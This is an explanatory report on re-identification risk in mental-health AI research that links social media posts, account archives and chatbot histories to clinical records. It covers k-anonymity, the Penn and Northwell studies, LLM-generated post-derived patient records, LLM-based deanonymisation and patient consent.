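# Privacy and re-identification when social media posts are linked to clinical records for mental-health AI

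## What the data are and what it means to identify someone

Researchers who train artificial intelligence (AI) for mental health want to know how people with depression, bipolar disorder or psychosis write and behave between appointments. Some teams link years of a person's social media posts to that person's diagnosis from a clinic, with their consent, to create a linked profile. Other teams have no clinical data. They collect strangers' posts and turn them into post-derived records, which are documents laid out like patient records. They may do this with a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can summarise, compare and reason about what people write. The people who wrote the posts do not know that these records exist. In both cases, someone who gets hold of the data may be able to work out whose they are.

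Nora Pike is an invented patient, a 34-year-old veterinary nurse in Leeds. For six years she has posted on Reddit, a discussion site where people write under usernames, about greyhounds, night shifts and, since last winter, not sleeping. Her psychiatric clinic has notes on her eleven-day admission in March, the break-up before it and a change of medication. A university team has her score on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which patients rate nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. She scored 17 out of 27, which counts as moderately severe.

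While the three sources are kept separate, each is incomplete. Reddit's readers know about Nora's greyhounds and insomnia but not her name or diagnosis. The clinic knows her name and diagnosis but has never seen her posts. The university team has a number beside a participant code. Once a project joins the sources, anyone who recognises one part of her entry can read the rest. A colleague who knows that Nora keeps greyhounds and missed eleven days of work in March could pick out her entry and read the clinic's account of the break-up. Her Reddit account also goes quiet on the days of her admission, and every such overlap between the sources shrinks the candidate pool, the set of people among whom an attacker looks for a match.

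Nora could also end up in a dataset without any of this. Suppose a company she has never dealt with copies her Reddit history and has an LLM write it up as an intake assessment, with an estimated age, a list of symptoms and a probable diagnosis. No clinician contributed to it, and the diagnosis may be wrong. But the assessment is based on posts she wrote, which anyone can still read on Reddit.

### The kinds of data

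Public posts are the easiest to get, because anyone can read and search them without asking the author. Semi-public posts sit behind a weak barrier, such as membership of a closed group or a friends-only setting. Their authors write for a limited audience, but anyone in that audience can copy the posts. Support groups are an obvious place to find posts by patients. *Participation in patient support forums* (2020), a study of the re-identification risk to people with rare diseases, used patients' accounts gathered by hand from Facebook support groups, hospital websites, fundraising pages and media articles.

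A downloaded account archive contains much more. Platforms let users save a copy of their own account, and studies with consenting patients often start from that copy. *Clinician Perspectives on Using Computational Mental Health Insights From Patients' Social Media* (2021) describes a prototype built on the Facebook archives of eight patients with mood disorders. The archives averaged about 7,100 timeline posts and 21,000 messages each over six and a half years, and also included check-ins and records of whom the patients had befriended. The team added each patient's diagnosis and hospital dates. These eight patients were the most active of 110 contributors, so a typical archive is smaller. Their messages outnumbered their posts by roughly three to one. Some archives also include pictures. In *Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data* (2022), patients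 provided Facebook, Twitter and Instagram archives, including profile photographs, and the researchers linked them to diagnosis codes and the dates of every psychiatric admission.

Clinical data vary just as much. A PHQ-9 score is a single number that many people share, while a diagnosis with exact admission dates is much more specific. Identifying details are harder to remove from clinical notes and interview transcripts because these are prose. Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych (2025) point out in *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* that people in therapy talk about where they live, how old they are and what other health problems they have. A data manager can delete such details from a table, where each has its own column, but in a narrative they can appear anywhere, and an account of a life event can identify the person even without a name or date.

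### Identifiers, and what removing them achieves

A direct identifier is a detail that names or points to one person by itself. Nora's name, clinic record number and Reddit username are all direct identifiers. A name sometimes needs a second detail to identify someone, while an NHS number does not. *Data Anonymization for Pervasive Health Care* (2021) gives the example of two patients in one hospital trust with the same full name, where both name and address are needed to tell them apart.

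A quasi-identifier is a detail that many people share but that helps to single someone out when combined with other details. Leeds has plenty of 34-year-olds and a fair number of veterinary nurses, but few people there are both, and fewer still went into hospital in March. The best-known measurement of this effect is in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), which used summary tables of the 1990 US census. The combination of five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth was likely to be unique for 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people. The share was 53% with town instead of postcode, and 18% with county.

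Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. Two sexes, five postcodes and about 36,500 possible birth dates over a century give about 365,000 combinations for only 54,805 voters, so most voters probably had a combination to themselves. William Weld, then governor of the state, was on the list. His medical records were in a file on about 135,000 state employees and their families. The state's insurance commission believed the file was anonymous and had given it to researchers and sold it to industry. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the voter list had Weld's birth date, that three of them were men, and that Weld was the only one of those three who lived in his postcode.

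The 87% figure may be too high. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the analysis on the 2000 census and got 63%. Even at that rate, three facts that patients routinely give on hospital forms are enough to single out most Americans.

If the university team deletes Nora's name, record number and username, her record is de-identified, which means only that it no longer contains the identifiers on a particular list. It still contains her age, her job, her month of admission and the references to greyhounds.

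More often the team replaces her name with a code, say P-0417, and keeps a separate list that shows who P-0417 is. The record is then pseudonymised. A project that follows patients over time needs an arrangement like this so that it can add new posts and scores to the right record. It also needs a linkage key, the code or table that connects a person's posts to their clinical record. Anyone who holds the list of names can reverse the coding, which is why the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its *Introduction to anonymisation* (2025) that pseudonymised data remain personal data.

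Anonymised is the strict term, meaning that the data have been changed so much that no one is identifiable by "means reasonably likely to be used", a phrase from data-protection law. The average PHQ-9 score of 400 patients would normally meet this standard, but Nora's record, with six years of posts attached, almost certainly would not. The ICO gives the example of a health authority that removes names and addresses from medical records but finds that approximate ages, treatment types and treatment dates may still be enough to identify the patients.

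Official bodies disagree about which of these terms to use. The ICO discourages "de-identified" because UK law does not define it and readers may take it to mean anonymous. Garfinkel, Near and colleagues (2023) instead recommend "de-identification" in *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They avoid "anonymization" because nobody can know whether a second dataset exists that could be used to re-identify people. They also object to calling data anonymised once someone has destroyed the list of codes. The concern about a second dataset seems more relevant to social media than the ICO's concern, because that dataset clearly exists and is often public.

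Re-identification, which computer scientists also call deanonymisation, means working out who a de-identified or pseudonymous record is about. Nora's colleague did it without seeing the linkage key. It does not always require a name. Under the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* (2025), people are identifiable if someone can single them out and act on the information. A stranger who connects P-0417 to Nora's Reddit account can send that account a threatening message without knowing her name.

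### k-anonymity, and why posts do not fit it

Sweeney also described a defence in the 2002 paper where she told the Weld story. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. Rows that share a combination form an equivalence class. The table below shows six invented psychiatric admissions. Its quasi-identifiers are age, work and date of admission, and k = 3.

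| Row | Age | Work | Admitted | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39 | Human or animal health | January–March | Recurrent depression |
| 2 | 30–39 | Human or animal health | January–March | Recurrent depression |
| 3 | 30–39 | Human or animal health | January–March | Recurrent depression |
| 4 | 40–49 | Education | April–June | Bipolar disorder |
| 5 | 40–49 | Education | April–June | Anxiety disorder |
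| 6 | 40–49 | Education | April–June | Recurrent depression |

Nora's row is one of the top three. The other two belong to a 31-year-old paramedic admitted in January and a 38-year-old dental nurse admitted in February. The three rows look alike because the table uses broader categories, so someone who knows Nora's exact age, job and month of admission has a one-in-three chance of picking hers.

That person does not need to pick the right row, though, because all three rows carry the same diagnosis. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* distinguishes identity disclosure, where an adversary can put a name to a record, from attribute disclosure, where the adversary learns something new about a patient without knowing which record is theirs. A refinement of k-anonymity called l-diversity addresses attribute disclosure by requiring variety in the sensitive column within each class,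 as in rows 4 to 6.

This kind of protection removes detail from the data. In an example from the same paper, a dataset has three 17-year-old males who were admitted to hospital on the same day. Grouping ages into five-year bands increases the number of matching records to eight, but a researcher interested in 17-year-olds can no longer pick them out. Protecting each release separately also does not guarantee privacy when the releases are combined. Two tables that are each k-anonymous can interact unpredictably, and Garfinkel and colleagues warn of a "catastrophic loss of privacy" when they do.

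Sweeney stated that k-anonymity assumes the data holder can tell which attributes an outsider could match against other sources, and this assumption is the deeper problem for social media. A hospital can make a decent attempt at this for a table with five columns, but nobody can do it for Nora's Reddit history, where any phrase in a post about a greyhound's operation in a heatwave might be the one that a neighbour recognises. Posts also don't repeat the way table values do, so to reach k = 3 the team would need two other people who had written much the same things, or would have to cut the posts until there was little left to study. *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits* (2020), which linked consenting patients' Facebook posts to their hospital records, offers other scientists the de-identified data needed to reproduce its results, but withholds any individual's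 Facebook data because it may identify the patient.

Attackers used to have a similar difficulty, because older matching methods also needed structured data. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* by having LLMs extract features from raw posts, such as interests, demographic details and writing style, and then matching people on those features. In effect, the attacker's software builds the structured table that the data holder was unable to build.

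### Precision and recall

A re-identification attack can succeed partially, so researchers measure its success by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all targets correctly identified. Suppose an attacker tries to identify ten pseudonymous patients, names five of them and gets four right. Precision is four out of five, or 80%, and recall is four out of ten, or 40%. If the attacker instead names all ten and gets six right, recall rises to 60% but precision falls to 60%.

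In one experiment by Lermen and colleagues, an LLM with web search tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. The LLM identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the rest, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. Recall would probably be lower for ordinary pseudonymous accounts, because people who are trying to hide their identity leave fewer clues than these users did.

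An attack with low recall can still identify many people when the dataset is large. With 2% recall on 100,000 accounts, an attack identifies 2,000 people, and if its precision is 99% it misidentifies only about 20. Low precision causes a different harm, because every wrong guess attributes a psychiatric history to the wrong person. Precision also depends on who is in the candidate pool. If most of the targets are not in it, even a skilled attacker's guesses will mostly be wrong, unless the attacker knows when to abstain.

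### Three kinds of harm

Precision and recall here measure how often an attacker learns who a record is about. Identifying the patient in a linked profile exposes everything in it, both posts and clinical notes. Mandal and colleagues list workplace discrimination, social isolation and blackmail among the consequences, any of which could worsen the patient's condition.

Nora can be harmed even if nobody finds her row. If her employer learns that she took part in a study whose participants had all been psychiatric inpatients, the employer learns that she was one too. K-anonymity doesn't prevent this kind of disclosure, called membership disclosure, because blurring the rows leaves the description of the cohort intact. *Algorithms to anonymize structured medical and healthcare data* (2022), a systematic review, found a wide variety of methods against identity and attribute disclosure but only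 a handful against membership disclosure.

The remaining harm is the inference of a condition that the person never disclosed and that perhaps no doctor has diagnosed. In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, Merchant and colleagues (2019) linked the Facebook posts of 999 consenting patients, about 20 million words, to their medical records. For 18 of 21 disease categories, the language of the posts predicted disease better than demographic data alone, and the predictions were particularly good for diabetes, anxiety, depression and psychoses. *Real-world data and the patient perspective* (2019) cites work that predicted depression from Facebook language up to six months before the diagnosis appeared in the medical record. Better prediction across a group is not enough to diagnose one person reliably. But someone can lose a job over a wrong inference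 as easily as over a right one, and the ICO treats an inference about an identifiable person as personal data even when it is mistaken.

Staying out of the dataset does not protect people from a model's inferences, because a model trained on 999 volunteers will run just as well on the public posts of someone who refused to take part. Garfinkel and colleagues distinguish between what an analyst learns about people from their own data and what the analyst learns by applying a general pattern to them. Even differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a data release can reveal about any one participant, covers only the first kind of learning.

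When a record is derived from social media posts, anyone who traces the posts to their author can attach a name to the record's inference about that person's mental health, whether or not a doctor would agree with the inference. This does not reveal that the person belongs to a patient cohort, because the record was not drawn from one.

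## How posts and clinical records become patient profiles

To build a linked profile, researchers need a patient who agrees to share both social media posts and medical records. In March 2014 a team at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) began asking emergency department patients for their Facebook posts and records. The collection became a databank that the team calls the Social Mediome, by analogy with the genome. Padrez, Ungar and colleagues (2015), in *Linking social media and medical record data*, found that patients with a given diagnosis were more likely to use words related to it on Facebook than patients without it. But only about 7.5% of the Facebook posts were about health. Most were about ordinary life, and the databank keeps them because the later Penn models learn from everything a patient writes.

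### From the emergency department to 700 numbers

*Variations in Facebook Posting Patterns Across Validated Patient Health Conditions* (Smith, Crutchley and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team linked Facebook posts to clinical records. Staff approached adults who were well enough to take part and asked whether they used Facebook. A research assistant went through a written consent form with anyone who was willing and gave them a copy. Because the project starts with known patients in a known hospital, nobody has to work out who they are.

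Next, the patient logged in to Facebook and added the team's app. A second screen listed what the app would collect. Once the patient agreed, the app copied their status updates and a few account details, such as the number of friends. The Facebook account is another direct identifier. Because the patient had logged in as part of enrolment, the team knew whose account it was, which an attacker would have to guess. The team did not collect posts by friends, even those on the patient's own page, according to *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits*. A patient's own posts can still mention friends by name.

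The other half of the profile came from the hospital's electronic records, which gave the researchers each patient's age, sex, race and diagnosis codes. Some of the records went back to 1997. Patients also answered the PHQ-2, a two-question screen for depression, when they enrolled. Matching each record to the right Facebook account requires a linkage key. Smith and colleagues report that the posts and the medical data were both on Penn servers that complied with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. They mention no separate custodian for the key, so it seems that one institution held the posts, the records and the key linking them.

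The best-known analysis of these profiles is *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, by Merchant and colleagues. By October 2015, 1,772 participants had agreed to share their Facebook data, and 1,143 patients had shared both their social media and their medical records. The team kept the 999 who had written at least 500 words, the minimum it considered necessary for reliable language analysis. They had posted 949,530 status updates over up to five years, averaging about 20,000 words per person.

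A statistical model cannot use 20,000 words of prose directly, so the team turned each patient's writing into 700 numbers. Software first counted the single words and the pairs of neighbouring words in the whole timeline. A method called latent Dirichlet allocation then grouped words that tend to occur together into 200 topics. One topic contained "drink", "drunk" and "bottle", and another contained "stomach", "head" and "hurt". Each patient received a score for each topic:

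p(topic | patient) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | patient)

A patient's score for a topic is the sum of the contributions from each word in it. If 1% of a patient's words are "hurt" and the method assigns "hurt" to a pain topic with a probability of 0.6, the word adds 0.006 to the patient's score for pain. Besides the 200 topic scores, each patient's profile included their use of 500 individual words and phrases. The team chose these from the 20,000 most frequent ones because they were most closely associated with the diagnoses.

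The result contains no names or sentences. But each set of 700 numbers still belongs to one patient, and the analysis pairs it with that patient's age, sex, race and diagnoses, which can all serve as quasi-identifiers. Anyone who had the original posts and knew the method could probably recalculate the numbers and find the matching row.

The team then tested how well the numbers predicted each diagnosis. It trained a model on nine-tenths of the patients, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every patient had been in the test group once. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With Facebook language alone, the AUC was 0.66 for anxiety, 0.64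 for depression and 0.58 for psychoses.

These figures are modest, though they beat predictions from age, sex and race. An AUC of 0.58 is not much better than guessing. But doctors often work with weak signals, and in the same patients body-mass index predicted diabetes with an AUC of only 0.64.

Some of the more striking associations rest on very few people. Only 73 of the 999 patients had a diagnosis of psychosis. Patients who most often used a topic containing the words "want", "wanted", "give" and "ask" were 4.1 times as likely to have that diagnosis as those who used it least, but the confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 26.6. The sample was also unusual, because three-quarters were women, 71% were Black and 70% were aged 30 or under. Merchant and colleagues accept that other populations may need their own language markers.

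### Predicting a diagnosis before it is made

A model that recognises depression in the posts of someone already diagnosed may only be detecting mentions of appointments and tablets. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) studied 683 patients from one emergency department, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. To avoid this problem, they excluded everything those 114 patients posted after the date the diagnosis first appeared in their records. They cut off the comparison patients' posts at the same date.

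The model's AUC was 0.69. For patients who had posted enough, it rose to 0.72 when the model used only posts from the six months before the diagnosis, and fell to 0.62 when the posts it used ended three months before the diagnosis. Eichstaedt and colleagues say this roughly matches the accuracy of screening questionnaires measured against medical records. The comparison is loose because the questionnaire results came from 1,551 elderly adults, while the Penn patients were mostly young.

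This design also needs more detailed profiles. A study of what comes before a diagnosis requires an exact clinical date for each patient and a time stamp on every post, whereas Merchant and colleagues could work with a list of diagnoses. Later in the project, *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits* collected the date and main reason for every emergency visit and admission. The databank was also growing, and by December 2017, 4,587 patients had agreed to share their Facebook posts, although *Social media language of healthcare super-utilizers* used only the 1,830 who had written enough in English.

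### Account archives and psychiatric admissions

The Penn team recruited anyone who came through an emergency department, while researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, recruited psychiatric patients. In *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) objected that most earlier studies had relied on diagnoses that people announced online, which could not be checked. They recruited 223 people aged 15 to 35, including 79 with a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder, 74 with a mood disorder and 70 healthy volunteers.

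In a single visit, each participant logged in to Facebook and downloaded their account archive. The archives yielded 3,404,959 messages and 142,390 images. The messages were private ones to friends and relatives, and Birnbaum and colleagues expected them to be less edited and filtered than the status updates Penn had collected, which people write for an audience. From the medical records they took each patient's diagnosis and the date of the first psychiatric hospitalisation, then analysed the 18 months before that date in three-month blocks.

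An archive of private messages includes messages from people who have not consented, so the researchers used an automated process to discard the messages that participants had received. Photographs can also show other people, so the team reduced each one to measurements such as colour, contrast and size. The raw archives stayed on a firewalled server inside Northwell, and only derived features, such as word counts and colour values, left it for analysis.

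The paper doesn't describe the linkage key, but one step in the analysis shows that it still worked. The researchers identified 22 people whom their model had misclassified at least 80% of the time. Eleven of these were patients whom the model had put in the wrong illness group, and two of the researchers went back to the medical records to find out why. They could do this only because someone at Northwell could still match a row of features to a particular patient's chart, so the features were pseudonymised in the sense used earlier. Doctors had noted significant mood symptoms in seven of the eight patients with schizophrenia-spectrum diagnoses whom the model had mistaken for mood-disorder patients, which suggests that some of the model's mistakes were cases where the diagnosis itself was a close call.

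The model separated healthy volunteers from patients with mood disorders with an AUC of 0.77, and from patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders with an AUC of 0.76. It did less well at telling the two patient groups apart, with an AUC of 0.72. Using only messages and images from more than a year before the first admission, it still distinguished each patient group from the volunteers with an AUC of about 0.7. These figures are higher than Penn's, but the task was probably easier because the volunteers had passed a psychiatric screening. The Penn studies' comparison group was other emergency patients, some of whom may have had depression that no doctor had recorded.

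A later study with Northwell patients, *Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data*, tested whether such a model works on a new platform. Of its 268 participants, 141 had a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder. The researchers used posts from the six months before each patient's latest admission, provided that period included no other admission, and trained separate models on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter data. In predicting hospitalisation, the models averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.72 on the platform they were trained on and 0.43 on a different platform.

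The Twitter results deserve little weight because only seven of the patients had usable Twitter data. The researchers plausibly suggest that the drop occurred because people present different sides of themselves on different platforms. A participant's data from two platforms tended to be less alike than two participants' data from the same platform. The researchers conclude that future work should combine data from several platforms. This may well improve the predictions, but each account that a project adds to a profile is another direct identifier, and possibly another set of public posts that an outsider can compare with the profile.

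### Records made from strangers' posts

Linked profiles are slow and expensive to collect. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (De Choudhury, 2025) lists obstacles including the difficulty of recruiting seriously ill people and the need for a clinical partner. Many researchers therefore look for people who say online that they have a diagnosis, and treat the statement as if it came from a doctor. This costs little and involves no contact with them.

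De Choudhury and her co-workers trained models on three substitutes for a clinical diagnosis. The models did well on data of the kind they had learned from but poorly on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed, partly because people who announce a diagnosis on social media are not typical of those who have one. De Choudhury recommends that researchers invest in voluntarily donated datasets that include clinical information.

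*PsyCoProfile* turns social media posts into medical records. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues*, built it because most existing datasets cover one disorder at a time, while many patients have several. They started from PsySym, a collection of posts by 5,624 Reddit users who had reported a psychiatric diagnosis. Of these users, 1,213 fitted one of the six combinations of depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder chosen for the dataset. To be kept, a user needed at least ten posts that mentioned symptoms and at least twenty different symptoms, and the symptoms had to be consistent with the diagnoses. After two rounds of filtering, 502 users remained, and each user's posts became one record.

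Suppose Nora Pike had mentioned two diagnoses on Reddit and her posts had passed the filters. Simple keyword rules would search for her gender, marital status and any statement of her age. If she never gave her age, the software would search for passages that hint at it. It would search for her job in the same way and find her mentions of the night shifts and the veterinary practice. Other keywords would collect what she had written about her health, habits and relatives. Two classifiers would mark the symptoms and life events in each post. An LLM would then write all this up under the headings of a psychiatric record, from chief complaint to preliminary diagnosis.

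Wan and colleagues publish an example record of an unmarried student in her early twenties. It covers 28 months of symptoms, a hospital stay and both parents' psychiatric diagnoses. Eight psychiatrists reviewed samples during the method's development and could judge whether a record was plausible, but not whether it was true of the person who had written the posts.

The paper compares the 502 generated records with about 1,000 real, de-identified clinical records from a National Mental Health Center. The real records are not those of the Reddit users. The mix of diagnoses was broadly similar in the two groups, but the generated patients were younger, with a peak at ages 20 to 24 rather than 30 to 34, and were slightly more likely to have a family history of mental illness. This kind of comparison can show that the collection as a whole looks realistic, but not that any one record is accurate.

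Checking a profile against an individual requires one set of data to build the profile and another from the same person to compare it with. Chen, Lalor and colleagues (2025) had both in *PersonaTwin*, though they used no social media posts. They gave an LLM the survey answers and demographic details of more than 8,500 people and had it imitate each one. They could then compare each imitation with what the person had already written about topics such as their worries about seeing a doctor. Wan and colleagues could not do this because their only data on their 502 people came from Reddit.

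### From records to simulated consultations

Wan and colleagues used the 502 records to create a second dataset, *PsyCoTalk*, of 3,000 simulated conversations between a psychiatrist and a patient. A record contains too little to fill a long consultation, so they had an LLM invent ten past experiences consistent with each patient's record, such as taking the blame for a failed project at work. The LLM also wrote five versions of each patient's habits and background, partly taken from the record and partly made up.

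One copy of an LLM then played the patient and another played the doctor, while a third component steered the conversation through the questions of a standard diagnostic interview. Each record went through this ten times with different invented details, which produced about 5,000 conversations. The team kept the 3,000 that ended in one of the six combinations of diagnoses. These average 46 turns and are fairly convincing. When five psychiatrists judged whether short excerpts were real or generated, PsyCoTalk scored 5 out of 10 for realism, compared with 6 for genuine transcripts.

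The simulated doctor was less impressive at diagnosis, getting every one of a patient's diagnoses right in 31% of cases, compared with 22% for an LLM without the interview structure. These percentages should be read with caution because answers were checked against the diagnoses in the generated record, which came originally from what a Reddit user had said about themselves.

The records that Wan and colleagues call synthetic contain material of quite different origins. The age, occupation and family history can come straight from a real person's posts, the diagnosis is self-reported by that person, and the failed project at work is invented. A finished conversation mixes all of these. The team says it rewrote every post and kept no wording that could identify an author, but a reworded fact is still true of the person it came from.

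Unlike the Penn and Northwell profiles, a record derived only from posts has no linkage key, because there is no clinical record to link. This removes the risk of a stolen key, but it also means researchers cannot open patients' charts to see where a model went wrong, as the Northwell researchers did.

### Chatbot histories

People now tell chatbots things they used to post online or keep to themselves, and researchers have begun to collect these conversations in the same way. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), Sehgal, Folk and colleagues recruited 766 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada in spring 2026 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. With the participants' consent, the researchers linked 187,093 of their ChatGPT conversations to their scores on the PHQ-8, an eight-question version of Nora's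 nine-question questionnaire. Half of the participants contributed more than 105 conversations. No hospital took part, and the clinical half of each profile is a questionnaire score, which measures recent symptoms and is not a diagnosis.

The chatbot conversations are more revealing than most social media histories. A person alone with a chatbot at night may describe a marriage or a medical history in full, without the audience they would have in mind when posting on Facebook. The 195 people who scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms, devoted 5.7% of their conversations to mental health, compared with 3.1% for the others. They were also more likely to write between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

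Yet the conversations predicted depression scores poorly. The best model reached an AUC of 0.591, with a precision of 34% and a recall of 49%. It would flag about 280 people to find 95 of the 195 positive cases, while flagging people at random would be right about a quarter of the time. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak for screening and argue against treating such histories as clinical screening data.

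The Penn model, which scored 0.69 in 2018, predicted a doctor's diagnosis from posts written for friends. The newer model, which scored 0.59 in 2026, predicted two weeks of symptoms from conversations that were mostly about other things. These tasks are too different for the fall in scores to show a trend. Neither result is a good guide to what current AI can infer. Sehgal and colleagues used an LLM to label the topics of conversations, but their predictions, much like Penn's, came from regression on counts of words, word categories and topics. An LLM that read a person's whole history might do considerably better, so it would be unwise to assume from these low scores that anyone's privacy is safe.

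### What researchers and clinicians hope to gain

The case for linked profiles begins with the fact that clinicians see little of their patients' lives. Smith and colleagues point out that patients may spend only a few hours a year with their doctors. In primary care, where a visit can last as little as 15 minutes, doctors often miss depression. Social media posts record what people were doing and feeling at the time, which De Choudhury sees as an advantage over questionnaires, since those rely on memory and are given infrequently.

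The main hope for these profiles is earlier treatment, since psychiatric symptoms often go untreated for months or years and early-intervention services have improved outcomes for people who reach them. Birnbaum and colleagues imagine clinicians using Facebook data like an X-ray or a blood test, as evidence to consider alongside the examination. Eichstaedt and colleagues propose software as a first filter. It would pick out consenting patients who might be developing depression, who would then fill in a questionnaire or see a clinician. Because of this follow-up, some false alarms are acceptable, which makes an AUC of about 0.7 more useful than it sounds.

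Wan and colleagues derive records from posts to train and test systems that can screen for several disorders in a single conversation, particularly where clinicians are scarce. They rule out any use in patient care. Sehgal and colleagues hope to improve chatbots. A designer would need linked data to notice that, in conversations about health, ChatGPT recommended a professional about as often to people with high depression scores (16.9%) as to everyone else (16.0%), even though people with high scores sought support more often.

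These are still only hopes, because none of the studies described here tested whether a prediction led to better care. The Penn and Northwell researchers worked with text that people had already written and illnesses that doctors had already recorded. Birnbaum and colleagues say the next step is to follow patients forward in time. That requires keeping the linkage key, whereas a team that only wants to train a model can destroy the key once it has joined the data.

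## What people consent to, and what they do not

In the emergency department study at Penn, staff approached 5,256 patients, of whom 2,717 used Facebook or Twitter. Of those users, 1,432 (53%) agreed to take part. *Linking social media and medical record data* reports that 1,008 of these participants (71%) then agreed to let researchers compare their social media data with their medical records. That is 37% of all the Facebook and Twitter users approached, including those who had declined to take part.

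Participants who shared their data were slightly younger than those who did not (29 against 32 on average), and more of them posted at least once a day (42% against 29%). A databank of volunteers therefore over-represents frequent posters, who also leave the most text for anyone trying to identify them.

### Agreeing to some data and refusing others

*Cohort profile* (Bye, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes 3S-YP, a study of self-harm among 362 people aged 13 to 25 who used mental health services in south London. The consent form had a separate box to tick for each kind of data. Of the participants, 95% gave access to their health records and 78% agreed to share their social media data, but the researchers obtained usable social media data from only 110 people (30%).

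Even the 95% figure needs careful interpretation, because the researchers recruited from a register of patients who had already told a clinician they were willing to hear about research. They approached 1,288 of these patients, of whom 388 enrolled and 362 completed the first questionnaire. Some of the others may have disliked the idea or never read the text message.

A third project had a very different result. *Exploring the potential of online self-reported and routinely collected electronic healthcare record* (Marchant, 2020) describes SHARE UK, a self-harm research website that anyone could join. Of the 498 people who signed up, 85% joined a register for future studies, but only 15% agreed to let researchers link their data to their health records. Marchant also surveyed 2,733 people aged 10 to 24 who had self-harmed, and found that having to give an address for the linkage was a significant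 barrier.

The 3S-YP researchers had found their participants through the hospital trust's records, so participants only had to tick a box, while people who joined SHARE UK from home first had to give a direct identifier. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the two British projects. The gap is also smaller when the 3S-YP figure is calculated from the number of people approached, as in the table.

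| Project | People asked | Agreed to share social media data | Agreed to share health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn | 2,717 Facebook or Twitter users in an emergency department | 1,008 (37%) | The same 1,008 |
| 3S-YP | 1,288 patients on a research register | 283 (22%) | 345 (27%) |
| SHARE UK | 498 people who had joined the website | Not part of this request | 76 (15%) |

These groups are too different to rank, but in each project, most people who could have contributed to a linked profile did not.

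### Reluctance and the trouble of downloading

In 3S-YP, 283 people agreed to share their social media data, but 173 of them are missing from the usable data. For *Factors that affect clinical youth engagement in digital mental health research*, Bye, Wilson-Lemoine and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 participants about what had happened.

Much of the trouble was technical. Participants had to ask the platform for a copy of their account, wait for an email and download the file before the link expired. One participant who had done this pointed out that anyone who missed the deadline had to start again. Everyone who tried needed some technical help, and a few still could not get their data after several attempts. Although 86% of the cohort agreed to share smartphone data, the study's app could collect usage data only from Android phones, and most participants had iPhones. The researchers obtained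 phone data from 48 people.

Some interviewees also thought of social media as an escape and found the request intrusive. None of the interviewees were willing to share the content of private messages or data about their friends and followers. They were generally comfortable sharing reactions, comments and search histories, as well as data from platforms they used less or where they posted publicly. The Northwell researchers, however, had collected their participants' private messages. "Social media data" on a consent form can therefore mean data that nearly everyone would share or data that many would refuse to share.

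The interviews are better evidence about difficulty with the download than about refusal to share. Fifteen of the 16 interviewees had agreed to share social media data, and 10 had provided usable files, so they were more willing than the cohort as a whole. Difficulty and refusal are also hard to separate completely, because not completing a download is an easy way to say no. A project that makes sharing easier will collect more data, but it will also remove a step at which people can reconsider. The Penn app copied a patient's posts as soon as the patient had logged in and agreed, whereas 3S-YP invited participants to upload their files three times over six months.

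Some people also misunderstood what they were agreeing to. One interviewee thought "smartphone data" meant that the researchers would hack into the phone and collect whatever they could find. That mistake made the study sound more intrusive than it was. The opposite mistake would be harder to notice, because a participant who thinks "social media data" means only public posts has no reason to ask about private messages.

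### The case for not asking

Researchers who work only with public posts, including those who turn them into post-derived records, usually don't ask anyone for consent. The simplest defence is that the posts are already public. *Care is not care if it isn't person‐centred*, a study of tweets about health care, treats signing up for Twitter as consent to third parties using one's tweets. It quotes tweets word for word, while acknowledging that readers can find the originals by searching. But few people read a website's terms, so this consent is much weaker than the consent Nora would give by ticking a box about her own clinic records.

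A more practical argument is that researchers could not ask everyone. For *MindSET*, Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025) collected about 13 million Reddit posts by some 50,000 people who had said they had a psychiatric diagnosis or a condition such as autism, and about 32 million more by 171,000 comparison users. Many of these people will have abandoned their accounts. Those who could be reached would get a message from a stranger who had noticed their diagnosis, which might upset them more than the research itself. The people who replied would also be an unusual group, as the Penn volunteers were.

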